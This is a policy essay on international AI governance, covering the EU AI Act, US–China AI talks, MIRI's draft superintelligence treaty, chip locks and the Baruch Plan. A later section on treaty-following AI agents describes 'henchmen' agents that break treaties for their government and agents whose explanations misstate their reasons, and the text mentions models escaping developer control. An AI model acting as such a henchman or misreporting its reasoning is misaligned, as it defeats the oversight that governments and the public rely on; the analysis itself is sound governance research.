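The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, binds companies in all 27 member states without any further vote in national parliaments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that run chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states. After further bargaining, the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, though the risk of being outvoted probably made the three more willing to compromise.

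The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The European Commission alone enforces these rules on general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies face the same rules if they offer their models in the EU, although their governments have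 no vote on the rules. These companies can avoid the rules by staying out of the European market, so the Act does not limit what a company trains and uses only in the United States.

The Commission may also change the training threshold as technology develops. The European Parliament or the Council can veto the change within a few months, but a veto in the Council takes a qualified majority, so one government cannot block it alone. This power is the closest existing parallel to an international council that could lower a cap on AI training, but a company that crosses the EU's threshold takes on safety duties, whereas one that crossed a cap would be breaking the law.

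Common institutions can relax rules as well as tighten them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The changes made in 2026 delayed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products were delayed to August 2028. No member state could have extended the deadlines or kept the original ones on its own.

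A member state cannot withdraw from the AI Act without leaving the EU under Article 50, which was costly for the United Kingdom. This makes the commitment more dependable than one made in a separate AI treaty with the same notice period, because a government is unlikely to give up its place in the single market over a rule about testing AI models.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a state or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties already make national security the sole responsibility of each member. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on governments that had required phone and internet companies to retain customers' data. It held that a government could not escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protected national security. The Act seems written to meet a similar argument, because it protects the members' powers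 over national security "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the work. A contractor that built a system only for the French armed forces would therefore be exempt, but if it sold the same system to hospitals, the Act would cover that use.

### China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it launched a year later. The Chinese government presented the idea largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinate national rules.

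An international organisation's decisions bind its members only as far as its founding agreement provides. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues that the new AI organisation should set binding safety standards for high-risk civilian AI, monitor compliance and help settle disputes. Members would start with a framework treaty and take on further obligations through protocols as they reached agreement. All states would have equal standing in the main assembly, which would give developing countries more influence.

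That is an argument about what the organisation should become, not evidence of what its members accepted in July. It also fits poorly with China's stated preference for consensus and respect for digital sovereignty. If each member had one vote and a majority could adopt binding standards, the others could outvote China in an organisation it had proposed. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to limit majority votes to recommendations.

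Völkerrechtsblog also describes an arrangement somewhere between a recommendation and a binding rule. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt safety standards for aircraft and airports by a two-thirds vote. A state can decline to follow a standard without leaving the organisation, even if it lost the vote, but it must notify the organisation of the difference. Most states follow the standards, partly because others can see when they do not, and partly because they want their airlines to be able to land abroad.

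A similar rule might work well for testing methods or for labelling AI-generated video, because companies benefit from meeting the same standard everywhere. But it would work badly for a cap on AI training, because a government could give notice that it was departing from the cap just when it wanted to exceed it.

Even this ambitious proposal, by one advocate of a strong organisation, leaves military AI to separate treaties. Evidence of what states have accepted has to come from the other agreements.

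### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have dealt with military AI directly, but only through informal arrangements. Their delegations were badly matched at their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

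Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts that the Geneva channel disappeared when the American administration changed. No withdrawal clause applied, so neither government had to give notice or a reason. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

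In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. In preparatory talks, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Two months later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

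The two governments promised to hold the next exchange "by November", in the American statement, or "in November", in the Chinese one. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November, and both raised AI. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, and neither does the Reuters report of Bessent's comments afterwards, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These sources show that the presidents discussed AI in November, but not that their officials held the promised exchange.

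The evidence for the understanding on military AI is largely what Bessent told CNBC the next day. He said in one sentence both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different promises, since a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua reports only that Xi called for both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

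### Could a television interview bind a state?

A state can bind itself by a public promise, without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by French leaders, including the defence minister's remarks on television, had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The judges asked whether France had intended to bind itself, and found that it had, because its statements were clear and addressed to the whole world.

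In 1986 the same court was more cautious about a statement by Mali's president, who had told journalists during a border dispute with Burkina Faso that Mali would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges did not treat the statement as binding, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

The second case is closer to the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent was describing what two governments had agreed, and they could have written it down and signed it. His two versions of the promise also differ too much for a court to know which to apply. The September statements are clearer, but they announce plans to talk and set up a channel, without specifying what either state must do when an incident occurs. None of this looks legally binding, although either government would suffer some political damage if it openly abandoned it.

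The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a firmer duty of this kind in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could start a nuclear war. The agreement was legally binding and had no end date. It did not limit either side's weapons, so both could accept it while the arms race continued. A similar agreement on AI could require a government to report that a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking computers in the other country. Both sides would gain from such a rule, but they would have to settle what counts as an incident, which they have so far left open.

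### Do obligations weaken near national security?

| | Who decides? | Can others outvote a state? | How may it leave? | What does leaving cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Mostly each government | No | On about three months' notice | Little beyond reputation |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions, with the Commission enforcing the rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Only by leaving the EU | Membership of the single market |
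| US–China arrangements | Each government | No | At any time, without notice | Reputation, and warnings from the other side |

The AI Act contains the strongest obligations but excludes military uses, while the US–China understanding is about military uses and contains the weakest. This difference in strength may have more to do with who made the agreements than with what they cover. The AI Act is strong because it relies on institutions that Europeans spent decades building for other purposes. The United States and China are rivals with no common court or parliament, and their trade agreements are often fragile too.

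A better test is how the same states treat civilian and military AI. The EU's members already let a common court overrule their parliaments, yet they kept national security out of the AI Act. The Framework Convention is optional for national security and excludes defence completely. In both cases the obligations stop at the more sensitive subjects, even though the parties are mostly allies.

Arms control treaties show that states sometimes accept strict obligations on security. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into military bases, and most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Governments will accept such obligations if they want to keep a weapon from their rivals more than they want it themselves, which is not yet the case with military AI.

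The existing rules on AI also cover security problems. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are asked to guard against large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical and biological weapons. European governments have, however, exempted their own military and security work.

One reading of this record is that states refuse to be bound where it matters most. European history gives this some support. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have created a common European army. Seventy years later, the EU has gained power over many other subjects, but national security is still the responsibility of each member state.

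The other reading is that states begin where agreement is easiest and go further once they have worked together. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they signed a treaty with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences. The crisis may explain this progress better than the hotline does, but the example shows that larger agreements can follow a modest one.

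The move from Lima to Shenzhen slightly supports the second reading. In 2024 the two presidents spoke only about nuclear weapons, but according to Bessent they have now covered all major military operations. However, the new promise requires very little of either side, since few commanders would want software to start a major operation without them. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That helps explain why both governments could accept it, but it also makes the understanding weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit that slowed them down.

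For AI, the record so far fits the first reading better, though it covers only a few years. The two governments could soon provide more evidence. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A signed text that defined an AI incident and required each side to report one would go further than anything the two governments have announced, though it would still not limit anybody's AI.

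## A draft treaty to ban superintelligence

No government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a detailed proposal for such a limit. In November 2025, MIRI published a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives far more power to the United States and China. Both versions rest on the view, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

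The drafts define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the drafts limit computing power instead. They ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded this cap. Governments must report runs above 10^22 in advance. They must also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. An unauthorised run above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

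Both versions also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues defend this with an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two thirds each year. A cap on computing power alone would therefore become less effective every year, until ordinary computers were enough to build the banned systems.

### A council without a veto

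The book's draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. The council would have the same five permanent members as the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, but no member would have a veto. Ten members make a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting can change the cap. Six votes could therefore be enough to lower the cap for every party, even if neither the United States nor China voted for it.

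If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director-general could immediately change the cap, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Ordinary progress hardly requires this power, since at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed cap loosens by only about 9 per cent in thirty days. But they also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. Another invention on that scale could make the cap useless before the council had time to act.

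Any one party could block an amendment to the treaty's main text, but the council and the director-general could change the numerical limits without an amendment. A government would therefore know what kind of activity it had agreed to limit, but not how strict the limit might become. That commitment is far more open-ended than the promise in the *Wimbledon* case.

A majority of the council could also order a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, compared with 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Until then, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country could face up to twenty such inspections a year. However, the host must approve the inspectors, which might make these inspections much less effective. The agency would keep lists of people whom governments had accepted in advance, but the draft does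 not specify what happens if a government accepts hardly anyone.

The treaty would also affect internal sovereignty. Each party would have to punish banned research under its own law and offer asylum to people who report violations elsewhere. The agency could interview AI researchers and monitor their jobs and "whereabouts". (The later version drops that last word.)

### A version for two powers

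Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later admit others. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical staff's decisions. A training run above 10^22 calculations needs written approval from on-site inspectors representing each country. A challenge inspection also needs both members' consent, so neither can be forced to accept one. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other, and their draft gives both governments everything the technical staff learn.

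They justify this arrangement by pointing out that no agreement on AI can work without the United States and China. They also want rule changes to need the consent of only a few parties, so that the agreement can keep up with the technology. Neither country has shown any willingness to be outvoted by a majority, and the arrangement largely removes that risk.

The terms for other countries are harsher than in the book's draft. The council can amend the whole agreement by itself, and its amendments take effect for everyone. Brazil could join because the text gave it a right to leave, and later find that the United States and China had deleted that right. It would then be in a similar position to a Soviet republic under the 1990 secession law, when Moscow could rewrite the rules on leaving. This defect seems unnecessary, because the council could keep its power over technical limits even if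 changes to the withdrawal article needed every party's consent.

### Giving up the chips before leaving

The withdrawal article is almost the same in both versions. The treaty has no end date, but each party may leave "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from older arms treaties. A party must give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

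The next paragraph of the article has no close precedent, as the notes to both versions acknowledge. During those twelve months, the departing state must help the agency certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It must hand over all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. The threshold for a large cluster, 16 H100 chips, is so low that the state would lose much of its capacity to run existing AI models as well as to train new ones. The draft also counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or finer as "advanced". Read literally, the requirement could cover factories that make chips for cars.

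The article does not specify whether a state that refuses to do these things has still withdrawn. On the more natural reading, its membership ends after twelve months anyway, and it remains responsible for breaking a promise while it was a member. But an agency that wanted to stop a departure could argue that withdrawal is invalid without a certificate. Negotiators should rule out this reading because it would take away the unilateral right to leave.

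Even a state that complied fully would be subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, any party may take necessary and proportionate steps to stop them, including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, a party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

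### Members, leavers and outsiders

A right to leave is good evidence of sovereignty if a state can decide for itself to leave, can do so within a fixed time, and the other members do not use force to keep it in. Under the book's draft treaty, a member would meet the first condition because it judges its own supreme interests and can block any change to the withdrawal article. It would meet the second if the twelve months run out regardless of the certificate.

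The third condition is harder to apply. The draft does not authorize attacks on a state for leaving, but it does authorize them on a state that leaves and then exceeds the cap, since exceeding the cap counts as pursuing superintelligence. A state could therefore leave the treaty and still be subject to its main rule. This defeats the second premise of the exit argument, that if a member may leave by its own decision, a union can bind it only while it consents. Supporters could reply that the state accepted this consequence when it joined, just as EU members accept a notice period. But the EU's notice period ends after two years, while a state that leaves the treaty remains exposed to Protective Actions indefinitely.

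A state that left the treaty would probably still be externally sovereign, although much less free in practice. It would keep its own foreign policy and its seat at the United Nations, and nobody could give it orders on subjects outside the treaty. Cyprus is a partial comparison. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order, and Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974. Nearly every other government still recognizes Cyprus as a sovereign state. But Turkish troops are still there, which shows the risk of letting one country decide for itself when to enforce a treaty.

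A treaty cannot impose duties on states that never joined it. The draft nevertheless denies these states large chip clusters and exposes them to the same Protective Actions. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Most governments also reject the use of force against a danger that is not yet imminent. Bombing a non-member's data centre would therefore normally violate its sovereignty.

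The notes to the draft cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. Those sanctions came from a body with authority over every UN member, and they did not authorise force. They support a different design, in which the Security Council would impose the cap on states outside the treaty, giving the coalition a legal basis that its own treaty cannot.

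### Would a superpower sign?

When Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced the November version on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that no superpower would agree to harm itself by handing another body power it could never take back. The reader also thought it politically unrealistic for members to regulate states that had not signed, and added that if China proposed the agreement, American politicians could accuse China of trying to slow the United States down.

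A co-author of the report replied, admitting to little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and relying mainly on an argument about incentives. The report describes a world in which at least some leaders are seriously worried about superintelligence and their countries withhold AI hardware from countries outside the treaty. A government that joined would get chips to run existing models, while one that stayed out would either have no chips or risk interference with its AI projects, so neither refusing nor leaving would look attractive.

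This is a good answer for a country such as Brazil, which imports its advanced chips. It doesn't explain why the United States or China would join, because the incentives exist only after both have joined. The veto in the November version partly answers the reader's objection, since the superpowers would run the new body themselves. But if the United States later wanted to raise the cap, China could refuse, and the United States could leave only by giving up its data centres. The United States would have yielded power to China instead of to an agency, which American voters might like even less.

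The incentives also create a legal problem. Members may refuse to sell chips to an outsider, which is ordinary pressure. But if they obtain its signature by threatening to bomb its data centres, its consent would be void under the Vienna Convention unless the threat was lawful. A coalition that wants its treaty to bind new members should therefore recruit them by offering access to chips, without threatening Protective Actions.

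The case for the two superpowers to sign has to rest on fear of what they might build. Abecassis, one of the report's authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and gives examples of former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate. But states in a wartime alliance can usually see their enemy, while leaders would have to accept this threat largely because of arguments about machines that do not exist yet.

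### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke proposes a less demanding treaty for the NATO countries and China. For five years, it would cap the computing power used in training. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any party could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, and it would not have to surrender its chips.

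Finke takes the two-stage approach from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. Its parties first committed mainly to research and cooperation, then agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He thinks AI is advancing too fast for states to wait that long, so in his plan the cap applies from the start and only the conditions for relaxing it come later. He wants the parties to approve those conditions themselves, because governments differ in how much risk they see and might not join if an independent body could decide for them.

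He also grades several ways of ending or loosening a cap. The table gives his grades for how well each preserves sovereignty and how accurately it reflects whether the risks are under control.

| What would end or loosen the cap | Sovereignty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | High | Low |
| The parties specify the conditions later | High | Not graded |
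| A fixed term expires | Medium | Low |
| The world becomes better prepared for advanced AI | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents for a time | Medium | Medium |
| States set up a global AI project | Low | Medium |
| Nothing, because the treaty has no such condition | Low | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy above sovereignty, but he still recommends a withdrawal clause and a fixed term, which both score low on accuracy. Each gives the parties a way out if they never agree on better conditions. He admits that AI companies could spend the last months before a known expiry date preparing to train much larger models.

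The treaties also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. Under the November version, the ban continues until both the United States and China want to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for years of success in making AI systems reliably safe, which could take decades. Finke does not say what happens if the parties to his five-year treaty cannot agree on new conditions or an extension. The treaty would presumably lapse, so one unwilling government could end the cap, which makes his plan easier to sign.

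### How long should notice be?

Finke's four months are meant to protect a member from an outsider, but a notice period also has to protect the other members from the state that leaves. They stay safe if

*notice period + the leaver's build time ≥ the others' response time.*

The build time runs from the day the state leaves until it can start a forbidden training run. The response time is how long the other members need, after the state gives notice, to respond effectively, such as by building a matching data centre. Finke's figures give a range for both, from four months, the fastest construction so far, to twelve months, the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale data centre (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor). Suppose the other members need the full twelve months.

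| The leaver's situation | Notice | Build time | Time the others have | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's treaty, slow construction | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months | Yes |
| Finke's treaty, fast construction | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | No, 4 months short |
| Finke's treaty, data centre already built | 4 months | None | 4 months | No, 8 months short |
| Book's draft, leaver gives up its chips | 12 months | At least 4 months | At least 16 months | Yes |
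| Book's draft, leaver has hidden a data centre | 12 months | None | 12 months | Just enough |

The sums hold only if the departing state cannot start building until its notice expires. If it can build during the notice period, the two periods overlap, and the other states have only the longer of the two. In the second row, they would have four months instead of eight. This is why a freeze on construction during the notice period matters more than a few extra weeks of notice.

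A longer notice period also delays a member that needs to respond to an outsider. Suppose the outsider needs twelve months to build its data centre and the member, starting from nothing, needs four. If the member gives notice on the day the outsider starts work, it can wait at most eight months and still finish in time. In the second row, the other members were safe only with at least eight months' notice. A notice period of exactly eight months would meet both requirements, with no margin for error. If the outsider could also build in four months, no notice period would protect both the member and its partners, and the treaty would need some way to keep chips from the outsider.

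The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a response. For Finke, responding largely means not falling behind. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a rival that builds its own superintelligence doubles the danger, and the only useful response is to stop the state that left the treaty. That might take weeks if other states can cut off its imported electricity or spare parts, and much longer if they have to persuade a nuclear power.

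### Locks on chips

Hobbes doubted treaties between states because no common power could enforce them. Locks built into AI chips might enforce some promises without such a power. The notes to both versions of the draft describe two options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side permanently shut down the other's, or manufacturers could build every new AI chip to work only with continuing approval from several states. If a country left the treaty, the others would withhold approval and its chips would stop working.

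Neither version requires these devices, though both say that worried governments could add them. A lock would penalize a state for leaving without anyone having to fire a missile, even if that state refused to cooperate. But it would also let other countries switch off the AI that ran a member's hospitals or air defences, perhaps during an unrelated dispute.

Each state's power over the others would depend on how many approvals a chip needed. Suppose five states, including the United States, each hold a key. If a chip needs all five, any one of them can shut down the AI of the other four. If it needs three, the United States can keep its chips running with the help of two allies, but three opponents can switch them off. Governments would thus face the same dispute over voting rules that they had in the council, but a defeated state could not simply ignore the result, because the hardware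 would enforce it.

The locks could also fail. Billions of dollars' worth of existing chips do not have them. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote controls would hold up today, because the technology is immature and an owner could evade some of them by refusing to update a chip's software. They would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. A country with its own chip factories could also make chips without locks, unless inspectors watched the factories too. Locks would therefore supplement inspections for some years rather than replace them.

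### AI agents that follow treaties

Some violations of an AI treaty would involve what governments do with AI they already have. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. An agent would work through several steps before it acted:

1. It checks whether the goal or the planned action raises an issue under the treaty.
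2. It finds the relevant article and considers the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the decisions of a tribunal set up for the treaty.
4. It estimates the risk of a breach and refuses to act if that risk is above an agreed level.

Two governments could agree, for example, that their agents would not attack each other's power grids or automate certain kinds of AI research. The article argues that this could require less intrusive monitoring than other treaties, since the limits would be built into the agents. Such an agreement would also reduce the danger from what the article calls "henchmen", loyal agents that break a treaty because they calculate that doing so would benefit their government. A state that used henchmen could not prove its good faith, even if it had never ordered a violation.

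Language models already do some of this legal work well. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and style. In another test, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary law but did not follow that method when they answered questions. An agent's written explanation might therefore be an unreliable account of why it decided that an attack was lawful.

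The article acknowledges that each government would also have to verify which agents the other was really using. This seems the most serious weakness, because a government that can install a treaty in its agents can usually remove it, much as Hobbes's sovereign can repeal his own laws. Combining the agents with locked chips might help if the chips ran only software that both sides had approved, but that would bring back all the problems of the locks. Treaty-following agents also would not stop human engineers from training a forbidden model themselves, so they seem better suited to rules about using AI than to a ban on building it.

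### What sceptics say

Many sceptics think powerful states keep treaties only when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. If states broke an AI treaty in the same way, careful countries would stop development while ruthless ones continued, which could be worse than having no treaty.

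Supporters can answer that neither agreement had the means to prevent cheating. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and the promise to Ukraine provided for little beyond consultations and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft AI treaty has far stronger monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede, though, that monitoring finds secret violations but cannot stop open ones, so they rely on sanctions and ultimately force to stop those. Such threats are credible against a small country, but carrying them out against the United States or China would risk a nuclear war.

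A more technical objection is that chips are harder to control than uranium. Developers might learn to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, or to spread the work over many small sites. The treaty's ban on research is meant to address this. The ban would cover relatively few people at first, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But a handful of scientists with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice. The treaty would probably slow such work considerably but not stop all of it.

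The hardest objection to answer is that leaders may believe their country would gain from winning the race. During the Cold War both sides expected to lose a nuclear war, but many people now expect the first country with superintelligence to win a lasting advantage, which gives each government a reason to cheat or to stay out. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to stop the race. But a government might accept that risk if it thought its rival would take it anyway. A treaty that both sides could verify would weaken this reason for racing, though it would not persuade a leader who thought the danger imaginary. President Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September suggests that much persuasion is still needed.

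Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon. They sketch a gradual path that begins with joint declarations, then adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Limits come only after these steps. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits the early part of this path. Neither government has offered the other a list of its largest data centres. Sharing one would mean giving up much less sovereignty than accepting a cap, and would show whether either government was willing to go further.

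## Joint ownership: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and proposals for a shared AI project

Some writers would let governments build advanced AI in a jointly owned project and stop everybody else from building it, rather than ban superintelligence for everybody. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

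In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping nuclear energy peaceful. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw the American preparations. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led their expert consultants.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone. The same uranium could serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as most research, with materials the authority supplied. Cheating would then be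 much easier to recognise, because a dangerous plant in anybody else's hands would be illegal whatever its purpose.

The consultants also planned for the authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance" (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). If the authority collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain a large advantage.

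President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and emphasised punishment much more. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or interfering with its work. He proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He thought there would be no time for a long debate because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. He dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation", and wanted national nuclear agencies to be subordinate to the authority wherever its work required it.

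Baruch did not mention a right to withdraw. A government that withdrew and kept the plants on its territory would have committed one of the offences he listed.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that banned making, keeping or using atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had such weapons at the time. The proposal did not include ownership by an international body.

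The Soviet Union objected to the American plan partly on grounds of sovereignty. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that in March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He rejected any body that could interfere in a state's economic life. In a later UN debate, his colleague Andrei Vyshinsky argued that the authority could paralyse a country's development. He called it an international trust that the United States would dominate because it could always count on a majority.

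Soviet views on inspection changed during the negotiations. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). By October one of the delegation's scientific advisers was warning Moscow that the Soviet side seemed to oppose any verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, recounts that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then suggested permanent international control with special inspection bodies, which Stalin approved on 9 November. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

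The two governments also disagreed about which steps should come first. Gromyko wanted to ban the weapons before working out the details of control, while Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the order of the plan's stages was unfair to the Soviet Union. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have abandoned the plan after the early stages and lost little.

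On 20 December the commission approved the plan in principle by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion (*Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission; Churchill Hits Burma Freedom*, The Harvard Crimson, 1946). It adopted its full report on 30 December, again by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place this vote in the Security Council.) In a cable home that day, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) listed Gromyko's main objections, which were that the report did not put the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that the ban on weapons should have come first.

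The commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto any decision in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Was sovereignty the reason?

The Soviet objections about sovereignty were serious. The plan would have put an international agency in charge of mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union, and the commission's votes suggested that a majority would usually decide against the Soviet Union. A state that expects to lose most votes has more to fear from majority rule, so the Soviet objection to being outvoted also reflected distrust of the majority.

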